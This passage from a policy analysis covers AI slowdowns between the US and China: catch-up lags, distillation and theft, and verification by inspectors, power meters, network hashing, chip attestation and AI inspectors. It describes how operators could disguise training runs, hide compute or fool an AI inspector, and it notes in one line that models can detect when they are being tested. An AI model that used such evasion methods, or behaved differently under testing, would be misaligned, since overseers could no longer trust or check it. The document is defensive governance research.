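A follower can also obtain a leader's capability with little or no training. The easiest way is to download an open-weight model, which anyone with enough chips can run. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which someone could copy in a little over two hours on a one-gigabit connection. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

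The time followers take to catch up therefore matters at least as much as the formula. Several organisations have measured it, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart, UK AISI.

| Comparison | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|
| Open models since January 2026, general capability (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Open models in October 2026, cyber capability (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
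| GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, cyber capability (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Chinese models since 2023, general capability (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, several benchmarks (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| China in August 2026, overall (AI Futures Project) | 4 to 8 months |

The lag depends on which skill is measured. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented this as a sign of how quickly the American lead could shrink. But UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed significantly worse than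 the newest frontier models in cyber tests, so Amodei's estimate may have been about right. A government worried about cyberattacks might have several months more than the general benchmarks suggest.

The lag also changes over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading company finds a new approach, pulls ahead, and loses its advantage as others work out how to copy it. A pause would therefore last longer if it began just after such a breakthrough. These comparisons mostly cover released models. Since companies use their newest models internally first, the real gap between American and Chinese companies could be larger, depending on what the Chinese companies have not released.

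### Training on a leader's outputs

Followers can also train their models on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. This is cheap because it takes little data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens can transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to another model. MiniMax, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of distilling from Claude, may have collected 100 billion tokens.

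Smaller models learn less from distillation. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. Models distilled from it scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion, and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their developers had in mind but worse on other tasks. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. On that estimate, distillation would close only part of the gap for a Chinese company with a tenth of an American rival's compute.

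Distillation's importance for the best Chinese models is disputed. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation made at most a relatively small contribution to Kimi K3, and that Moonshot succeeded mainly by improving its data, algorithms and training environments. If so, stopping American progress would slow Chinese companies less than many people expect.

Some of the limits discussed earlier could make distillation easier. A company that has to use 70% of its compute for customers will probably sell more access to its models, including to people who want to copy them. Under the nine-month rule, a foreign company could use a newly released American model for AI research months before the model's own developer was allowed to. American companies could avoid this by selling their best models only to customers they had checked, but this would reduce their revenue.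 IFP recommends that the government help companies counter distillation.

### Theft

A follower who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, including abilities that distillation would lose. The lag then shrinks to the time the theft takes. The AI Futures Project judges that American companies are far from secure against the intelligence services of a major state, so China could obtain very advanced AI just after an American company built it.

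If China can steal the best American models, faster American progress gives China better models too, which weakens a common argument against slowing down. The AI Futures Project argues that a country that slowed its AI development while rapidly improving security might end up with a larger lead at the most dangerous capability levels. That depends on whether security improves during the slowdown. IFP proposes that US agencies agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility, which they could do before any slowdown begins.

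A stolen algorithm is less useful at first than a stolen model, because the thief still has to do the training. But it stays useful for longer, since the thief can apply it to new models. A pause would not remove the risk of theft, because companies would still have their best methods on file.

### How long one country can slow down alone

The AI Futures Project estimates that China, which is 4 to 8 months behind the US, would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. Catching up would take longer than the current gap because American models and research now help Chinese companies progress. The estimate implies that, without new American work to learn from, China would advance at one third to two thirds of its recent pace.

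The cap formula gives a similar figure. A Chinese company with a tenth of its American rivals' compute and equally good methods would match their current models in one year if algorithmic efficiency grew 10 times a year, or in 2.1 years if it grew 3 times a year. This is only a rough check, because Chinese companies could do some distillation and acquire more chips in the meantime.

A partial slowdown would last longer than a pause. Let L be the leader's advantage in months of progress at the recent pace, f the follower's speed, and s the leader's speed during the slowdown, with both speeds expressed as fractions of that pace. The follower catches up after L ÷ (f − s) months. The table assumes a six-month lead.

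| Leader's speed | Follower at half the recent pace | Follower at the full recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 12 months | 6 months |
| One quarter of the recent pace | 24 months | 8 months |
| Half the recent pace | Never catches up | 12 months |

The right-hand column applies if Chinese companies no longer need much help from American research, as the evidence on Kimi K3 might suggest. Slower American development leaves less to copy, so the follower's speed would probably also vary between the rows.

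A government that wants to stay ahead can't use all of this time. If its companies need three months to train a new model, it has to let them restart at least three months before the follower catches up. If the follower needs a year to catch up, the pause can last nine months at most. The government would also need to know how far ahead it was, but the measured lags are uncertain by several months. If it expected China to take a year but the true figure was six months, it would restart after nine months, three months after losing its lead.

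One country can therefore probably pause for three to nine months without giving up its lead, or slow down moderately for a year or two. That may be enough time to improve security, run important safety tests or negotiate with a rival, but it isn't enough for research that takes many years. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could provide years, and potentially decades, because it would also limit the followers.

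These estimates are most reliable before automation, when followers progress at fairly predictable speeds. Epoch AI expects that leading companies may pull further ahead during the transition because they can run more of the best AI systems on their own research. That would give their government a larger lead to use for a slowdown, provided it also prevented theft.

After automation, the lead could disappear much faster. If open models remained about four months behind, followers everywhere could download a model able to do most AI research about four months after the leaders had one. Suppose this let a Chinese company work at four times the recent pace while American companies paused. The company would close a six-month lead in six weeks, less time than American companies would need to restart and train a new model.

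## Inspecting known laboratories and data centres

Inspectors with a complete list of a country's chips would know how much computing it could do, but not what it is using them for. Suppose a company declares a data centre with 100,000 H100-class chips and says it uses them only to answer customers' questions with an existing model. Inspectors have to confirm both that the chips did this work as described and that they did nothing else. A method can be good for confirming one and nearly useless for the other, so most proposals combine several methods.

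In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually verify compliance on its own. The three that rely on people are closest to ready. A determined state could probably get around the three technical ones until researchers solve a long list of problems.

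### Resident inspectors

The simplest method is to station inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests doing the same at AI companies. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes a much more thorough version, whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading companies, with read-only access to code, internal messages, work logs and records of chip use. They could also question employees and walk through data centres.

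Inspectors enforcing a ban on automated AI research might start with the jobs that use the most compute, reading the code and asking the people responsible what each job is for. Companies already keep most of the necessary records to manage their experiments. Inspectors could have AI systems search these records and flag anything suspicious.

Inspections can establish more than any other method because inspectors can judge the purpose of the work. A power meter may detect that a company is training a model, but someone has to look at the code and data to tell whether the training makes the model safer or more capable. Rules such as a minimum share for safety research are very hard to check without inspections.

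METR's work at Anthropic suggests that inspectors would struggle to measure how far AI has sped up research, because METR's staff could not say with much confidence even with the company's cooperation. Finding a large forbidden training run should be easier, because it leaves extensive logs and many employees would know about it. Scher also suggests having at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way, so that a cover-up would need more people to lie.

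Inspectors could start almost at once. A thousand of them at $300,000 each would cost only $300 million a year, or 0.6% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute for 2026. The main drawback is that a rival's inspectors would see nearly everything.

### Power meters

During training, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls with them. Chips serving customers produce a more irregular pattern, because requests arrive at different times. A meter on the supply cable can detect the difference without reading any data.

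Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether power readings can reveal AI training, using simulated data centres. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. They then tried eight ways of disguising the training. Only one was effective, hiding the training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise also took 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to get the same result.

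Inspectors could cope with this error rate. If they monitored 1,000 sites, they would have about one false alarm a day to investigate. A frontier training run lasts for weeks, so a violator would have to escape detection many days in a row. However, a disguise that works one day may well work the next, so the chances of detection on different days are not independent.

The main reason for caution is that nobody has shown that the method works at a real data centre. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) distinguished training from inference and other work with 97% accuracy on real hardware, but measured only a single chip, using a probe that took ten million readings a second. A meter for a whole site would provide far less detail.

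Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. The energy needed for one operation varies a lot, so inspectors can't convert energy into an exact amount of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a second paper by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), measured this on Nvidia's older A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the site's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of operation faster than others. An operator could definitely hide work equal to at least 41% of declared capacity.

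The limit fell to 5.9% when inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions. At the example site, hidden work could still equal the output of 5,900 chips. At the speeds assumed earlier, that many chips would take 16 months to reach 10^26 FLOP but only five days to reach 10^24. Even the best version of this method would therefore help enforce a high training cap but not a low one.

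### Network records and re-running a sample

Inspectors can also check a sample of the work itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for a device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device records a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint, of everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors can't reconstruct the data from the hash, but the hash will no longer match if the company later changes the data.

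The company stores the data, and inspectors store the hashes. Inspectors choose hashes at random, and the company sends the corresponding data to a secure facility. Computers there check that the data matches the hash and run the same inputs through the declared model. If the output differs, the company may have misdescribed its work. The arithmetic is the same as for checking chips' serial numbers: if 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed stays the same however many records there are, so sampling remains practical at very large sites. IFP compares this sampling to tax audits, which deter cheating although nobody checks every receipt.

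Sampling can confirm that a company's answers to customers came from the declared model, and the network device makes it hard to smuggle out the results of secret work. But a company could still do secret work and keep the results inside the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues are designing more taps, for the network between chips, that would record this work directly.

Re-running a computation also has to give the same answer each time. AI chips do many calculations in parallel and round the results, so two runs of the same computation can differ slightly, and someone cheating could blame a real discrepancy on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) aims to remove this excuse by making re-runs match exactly.

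A rival would learn little from the hashes, but the secure facility would hold extremely valuable data. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose that the countries involved build and guard the facility together, so that neither could read what the other sent. They think governments could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, but say the cost and difficulty of installing network devices at scale are unclear.

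The hardware is still at the pilot stage. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Amodo is building a system for re-running work on one rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another start-up, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such systems and publishes the results, including failures.

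### Chips that report on themselves

Some AI chips can already sign a statement identifying the code they have loaded, which is called attestation. They also have a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment, that keeps data private even from the owner of the data centre. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests using these features to ensure that every run of a model goes through agreed access controls, safety filters and logs. Inspectors would learn that the chip followed the rules without seeing what customers asked.

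According to Baker and colleagues, attestation could eventually become the most precise method, but it currently offers little protection against governments. A state that owns the chips can take them apart, and existing security features were not built to withstand that. Each side would also have to trust the other's manufacturers. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so China could not be sure that an Nvidia chip had no hidden functions, and the US would have the same problem with Huawei's chips.

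*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that new mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, they would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. If the stock of chips kept growing at its recent pace, that spread might take only about two years, which would bring the earliest date forward to mid-2030.

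### Data centres that can only run finished models

Governments could make a site bad at training models instead of monitoring whether it trains them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes dividing the chips into groups, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. A small group is enough to run a finished model, and slow connections can carry customers' questions and the model's answers because they contain very little data. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange far more data, so dividing them into groups of around a hundred would make training very slow.

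A model with 72 billion parameters takes up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending that much data takes three seconds over a connection of 400 gigabits per second, which is common inside data centres, but 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. If chips had to exchange that much data over the slower connection after every few seconds of computing, they would spend nearly all their time waiting.

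This method reveals only how the site is wired, and it needs no new chips. The owner would have to pay for rewiring and give up large-scale training there, and inspectors would need cameras or regular visits to check that nobody had restored the connections. Training methods such as DiLoCo, which exchange results much less often, weaken the limit, so inspectors might have to slow the connections further as those methods improve. MIRI's *Summary* of the same proposal describes chips that can't train large models at all as preferable. Some companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but did not design them to withstand a government's attempts to use them for training.

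A bigger problem is that an automated AI researcher is a trained model, so a refitted site can still run it. If each chip can support about one expert-level researcher, the example site could run 100,000 of them after its refit. They could also test many ideas there, since many useful experiments need only a few chips. A refit can therefore stop large training runs while still allowing much of automated AI research.

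### AI inspectors

An AI system could read a company's confidential records and report to the other side only whether the company broke a rule. The blog post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a working prototype. Both sides sign a plan that fixes the question, the code and the form of the answer. A publicly available AI model then reads the records inside a trusted execution environment, which releases only the agreed answer. If the answer is a single yes or no each week, the other side receives at most 52 bits of information a year, about enough to store six letters of text.

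When the system wrongly reports a breach, the accused company can submit more evidence to it. A public log records every appeal, so a company can't secretly keep appealing until it succeeds. Because honest companies can clear themselves, the two sides can have the inspector report breaches on weaker evidence, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer violations.

The prototype isn't ready for use between governments. Anyone can download the model, so a company could practise on its own copy until it found a way to mislead the inspector. The company might also give the inspector incomplete or false records. A reader suggested using five models from five countries, reporting only what a majority found, and letting the system query the data centre directly. IFP thinks AI inspectors will probably remain in a contest with people trying to fool them, so other methods should confirm what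 they find. AI inspectors also depend on the same protected hardware as attestation, so they share its weakness against states.

### Readiness in December 2026

| Method | What a rival learns | Current state | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Nearly everything | Usable now | A right of access and trained staff |
| Site power meters | When and how heavily the site works | Successful in simulations | Tests at real data centres; protection against tampering |
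| Network records and re-running | Hashes and the volume of traffic | Pilot on one rack | Months for a first device, longer for full-scale use; a shared secure facility |
| Chip attestation | Very little | Basic version in some chips | Roughly 3.5 to 8 years |
| Inference-only refits | How the site is wired | Possible with existing equipment | Rewiring and continued monitoring |
| AI inspectors | The agreed answer | Working prototype | Better hardware security; much harder to fool |

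IFP says that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and that even this count is optimistic. They also lack hardware to experiment on. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack can cost over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. These are small sums for a government or a large AI company, so the shortage of people may be harder to fix. IFP proposes that a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists fund the work. It also proposes contests in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements without being caught.

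A government that only wants to regulate its own companies needs much less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that existing tools are good enough for domestic reporting and licensing, and IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce domestic limits. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe several ways to check how foreign buyers use American chips, which officials, exporters or accredited auditors could put in place within about a year.

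Verification between rivals is much further away. Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. That effort has hardly begun because so few people are working on it.

### Whether new technology is necessary

Choussat and Khoja argue that a slowdown doesn't have to wait for any of this. They think whole-lab inspection could already enforce detailed limits on automated research and post-training, and that only political will is missing. Such inspection might delay dangerous AI by many years, giving the two countries time to develop less intrusive methods.

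The usual objection is that no government would let a rival see so much. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same data centre may serve ordinary customers, intelligence agencies and the military. Inspectors who came to check a training limit could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and where its bottlenecks are. Better analysis increases this risk, because an AI system that can detect a forbidden training run in harmless-looking data can probably find military secrets in it too. Governments that fear spying share less, which increases doubt about compliance and leads the other side to demand more access.

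Chinese experts have similar concerns. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets. She writes that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing the underlying data. This is true in principle, but IFP says such proofs still require far too much extra computing for frontier models.

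Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets will leak anyway. Employees change jobs and publish research, and a state can bribe insiders or break into networks. They are probably right that companies overestimate how much they could hide from a determined intelligence agency. But inspectors would have legal access to almost all of the secrets every day, while spies get only some of them, with effort and some risk of being caught. The country with the better methods would also give away more than it received, and could not take the knowledge back if the agreement collapsed.

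IFP shares the AI Futures Project's worry that governments without better tools might have to shut down data centres, pausing AI development instead of "pacing" it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements, also treats a complete shutdown as the last resort. A shutdown would be reliable at known sites, because an operator can cut the power to a whole data centre from one place. But it would also stop medical research, customer services and safety work that nobody wanted to restrict.

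### The US–Russian precedent

Choussat and Khoja compare their proposal to nuclear arms control, under which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's military bases and counted warheads for more than two decades. This is good evidence that rivals will sometimes admit inspectors even to sites central to their national survival.

However, the treaties limited what inspectors could see. New START, the most recent of them, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, but the host could first cover the warheads to conceal their design. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet, later Russian, inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They checked large loads leaving through the gates but did not supervise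 the work inside.

The closest AI equivalents to these treaties' inspections are counting chips, checking how they are wired, reading a power meter and recording hashes of the data that leaves a site. Whole-lab inspection would be more like letting Soviet inspectors read the internal mail of American weapons laboratories, which the treaties never required. Warheads are also easier to inspect than research, because they are countable objects that change slowly. The treaties are therefore evidence that governments will accept inspectors, but much weaker evidence that they will accept inspectors who can read everything.

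IFP fears that weak verification would make a slowdown too broad, but it can also make an agreement too narrow, as it did in 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, which needed inspections because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Daley recounts that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal. Governments that can't verify limits on automated research might likewise restrict only large training runs and let the research continue.

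Inspections can also stop suddenly. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. That gap did limited harm because neither country could transform its nuclear forces in a few months. If AI had automated most research, the same gap could give a violator time to get far ahead. Meters and network devices would at least keep recording during an interruption, and inspectors would notice if the host disconnected them.

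### Inspection at each stage

Before automation, existing inspection methods are probably good enough for known sites if the main rule is a cap on large training runs. A small number of inspectors can follow the few large runs, and power meters could soon help them. Researchers have to discuss their work with one another, so a violation involves many people who might report it or contradict each other in interviews.

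During the transition, inspectors increasingly need to find out what inference is being used for, as well as detect training. Power meters and refits give little help in identifying the purpose of inference. Inspectors would have to read the work themselves, have a trusted AI system read it, or re-run samples to confirm that the company used only approved models. Fewer employees would know what each project was doing, which would make interviews and whistleblowers less useful. However, AI systems that do research can leave a complete written record of their work, and Scher notes that monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people.

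After AI research is automated, laboratories could produce far more work than human inspectors could read. The inspectors would have to rely on AI inspectors, which might be less capable than the systems they were checking and whose honesty would be hard to confirm. Inspectors could still verify physical limits, such as whether a site had power or how its chips were connected. The most reliable rule for known sites might be to keep most chips off and use the rest to run approved older models under close monitoring.

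Automation may well arrive before the better tools. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, whereas new chip mechanisms are unlikely to be widespread before 2030. Governments that wanted to act in 2027 would have to choose between inspecting whole labs, shutting down most known data centres, and accepting a narrower agreement that left much automated research unrestricted. They could combine the first two by admitting inspectors to a few sites and closing the others, which would limit both the secrets exposed and the services lost.

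A temporary shutdown could give engineers time to finish some of the tools, but perhaps not much time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which each side declares its compute and allows audits. In its main example, one country starts six months behind the leader. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stayed stopped, but after two years it would need less than six months. In the model, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for only about 19 months. That might be long enough to install meters and network devices at the largest sites, but not to design new chips and replace the old ones.

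## Restricting research and finding secret projects

An international agreement might have to last for many years, and better algorithms would steadily make its limits on chips less effective. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research as well.

Under their draft agreement, anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would have to move them to a monitored facility. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a single chip could do after two and a half years what 16 can do now:

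16 ÷ 3^2.5 ≈ 1

Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible. Another discovery as important as the Transformer could undermine a chip limit sooner and with little warning. Someone might also find an approach to AI quite unlike today's that never needs many chips.

The draft would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread over many sites, and on better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would stay legal. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also covered every alternative to machine learning, whether or not it seemed likely to lead to dangerous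 AI. The newer wording would restrict less of the useful work but leave more room for dispute, since a better way to train a medical model may work just as well for a general one.

### How little compute a discovery needs

Large data centres show up in satellite images and power records, but a new method may begin with a page of notes and a test on one server. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute went into the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of these innovations.

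Scher puts the equivalent limit on total computation at around 10^21 FLOP. At the speeds assumed earlier, eight H100s would reach that limit in less than four days. They could repeat all the experiments in the original Transformer paper, about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, in three and a half hours. The draft agreement would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight.

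Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training and the methods that closed companies keep secret, so the true amounts of compute were higher, perhaps much higher. But these researchers had little reason to save compute, and would probably have managed with less under a cap.

The computing power used to make discoveries is also growing, roughly doubling each year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. Few isolated researchers could afford that many, but a government could hide them in an ordinary building. Growing compute requirements therefore help enforcement much more against individuals than against states.

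### Three kinds of violator and 28 mechanisms

Scher asks how governments could check whether three kinds of actor are violating research restrictions. A state might run a secret project with excellent security and its own hidden data centre, so other governments may not know there is anything to inspect. A known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek is easy to find and generally obeys the law, but its legal work may look much like forbidden research. Academics and others with few resources might continue forbidden research out of conviction, but Scher expects them to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a fundamentally new approach.

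He lists 28 mechanisms in four groups:

| Target | Mechanisms | Ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers; intelligence gathering |
| Known organisations | 12 | AI review of code; resident auditors |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods; monitoring what models are doing |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Not building models that can do AI research; not letting them spread |

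The ranking is informal and weighs effectiveness against cost, difficulty and loss of privacy. Five of the 28, including all three in the last group, prevent violations or encourage compliance but don't detect anything.

### How many people inspectors would have to watch

As long as people do the research, inspectors can focus on a fairly small group. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 named contributors to six leading models. After allowing for companies that don't publish such lists, they estimated that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many people matter for frontier research.

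Governments could afford to interview that many people. Suppose the group has 30,000 members and inspectors interview each of them once a year. If inspectors work in pairs, and each pair does one interview a day for 200 days a year, the work takes 300 inspectors. At $300,000 each, they would cost $90 million a year.

Most researchers would probably stop if the work became illegal, and investors would withdraw their money. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. For a field of 30,000 researchers, that would be equivalent to 300 to 3,000 remaining.

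If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a hidden site with a hundredth of the compute that a cap allows would reach today's capped capability in two years. If a ban left only 1% to 10% of the research effort and progress fell in proportion, the site would need 20 to 200 years. Progress would probably fall by less, because the remaining researchers would pursue the most promising ideas first. If it depended on the square root of effort, for example, the site would need six to 20 years. A state project might also recruit some of the best researchers, who would probably make more progress than a random sample of the same size.

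### Finding secret projects through people and documents

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the most effective at exposing secret projects. He suggests modelling rewards for whistleblowers on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme. People who report financial misconduct to the Commission can receive 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and the programme has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A secret state project might never pay a fine, so governments would probably need a separate fund for the rewards.

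Scher and colleagues would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, cancel any contract that forbade them to report, and treat retaliation as a breach of the agreement. They warn that a government might see cash rewards as paying its citizens to defect. Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between inspectors and employees, which would make it harder for a state to silence anyone. They would also let employees privately read some of their employer's declarations, so that they could recognise false ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible in less than a year.

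The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each member of a project that size had an independent 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 94%:

1 − 0.99^287 ≈ 0.94

For a project with 20 members, it is only 18%. The 1% is illustrative, and a state could lower it by choosing loyal people and watching them closely. But even a small research team needs others to buy the chips, build the site and maintain it.

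Intelligence agencies can search for secret projects without anyone's cooperation by intercepting messages, recruiting informants, and looking for unusual hiring or chip rentals. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. The IAEA also searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and inspectors could do the same with AI papers. Still, Scher expects secret AI research to be harder to find than past weapons projects, because it requires relatively few chips and nothing else bulky.

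Researchers usually keep notes, code and results, so a search may reveal what an interview would not. Scher suggests international search warrants, approved by a judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. He would let a researcher's own government oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but researchers may admit very little in front of an official who could have them punished. He also lists polygraphs and research into better lie detection, but notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

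### Checking known companies

Scher favours using AI inspectors at known companies, where they could search code and experiment logs for forbidden work such as a new training algorithm. Companies could also register their research plans in advance, which would prevent some honest mistakes and make an unregistered project much harder to excuse.

Inspectors could also test the company's models. If a model improved more than expected from its declared training, the company might have found better methods or data. Such a result would justify an investigation but not prove a breach, because nobody can predict a model's abilities precisely and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

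Checking large training runs may be more useful, because it could also limit secret projects. Someone could develop a new method on a few hidden chips but would often want a large data centre to make full use of it. If inspectors monitor nearly all large data centres and compare their code with known methods, they can stop the new method from being applied at scale, even if they missed the original research. This does not work if the hidden site is large enough to train a dangerous model by itself.

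### An inspection right that nobody has used

Once a government suspects a secret site, inspectors have to get inside. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members and has been in force since 1997, lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded such an inspection.

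Two years after a chemical attack on Douma killed about 43 people, Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, still described a challenge inspection as uncharted territory. Inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs, rockets and other munitions in Syria only in 2026, more than a year after the Assad government fell, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The new authorities supported the inspectors, but access still took time. The OPCW (2026), which carries out the convention, reports that it postponed a visit to undeclared items at a military base in 2025 because of a lack of security, and made the visit in January 2026.

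Governments may avoid requesting challenge inspections because they would have to reveal some of their intelligence, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and might face similar requests in return. The same concerns would probably discourage them from requesting AI inspections, so a right to inspect would be of little use unless governments were willing to use it.

Scher and colleagues' draft would require access within 24 hours and allow up to 20 inspections per country each year. The United States has 5,427 data centres, so inspectors could visit only about one in 270 each year and would need good information about where to look. While waiting for access, they could watch the site and search departing vehicles, which would make it hard to remove servers, but staff could delete research files in minutes.

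The draft also requires consensus on the agreement's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. That appears to let either country block an inspection of itself. The earlier version required only a majority of a 15-member council. Majority voting would remove the veto, but it might not be enough to get inspectors into a Chinese or American military base.

Inspections could never prove that there are no secret projects. Daley recounts how opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a country might muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but nobody was sure how practical it was. Opponents of an AI agreement could make a similar argument about eight chips in a basement. Governments would have to decide how much hidden research they could tolerate, which depends on how much a small project could achieve.

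### When AI does the research

Before automation, a secret project needs both chips and human experts, so governments can search for either. Afterwards, it needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. If each chip can support about one expert-level AI researcher, 1,000 chips in a hidden building could do as much research as about 1,000 human experts, within the range of 300 to 3,000 people estimated above. Automated researchers are also easy to copy, and prison would not deter them. Scher's estimate of 1% to 10% would therefore be a poor guide to how much research continued.

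Baker and colleagues expect that projects will still need leaders, overseers and staff to build and maintain data centres, any of whom might report a violation. But if a project needed only 20 people instead of several hundred, a leak would be much less likely.

The need for chips still limits what a violator can do. One person can hide a copy of a model on a disk but needs many chips to run thousands of AI researchers. Those researchers' experiments also need compute, which may leave fewer chips for running the researchers themselves. Scher notes that outsiders don't know how far a shortage of compute holds research back. If that shortage is the main obstacle, 1,000 AI researchers in a small building might achieve much less than 1,000 people at a company with a large data centre.

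At known companies, inspectors could monitor AI systems that do research much more closely than human researchers would tolerate. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could have this training removed, but the people who removed it might report this.

### Keeping research-capable models from spreading

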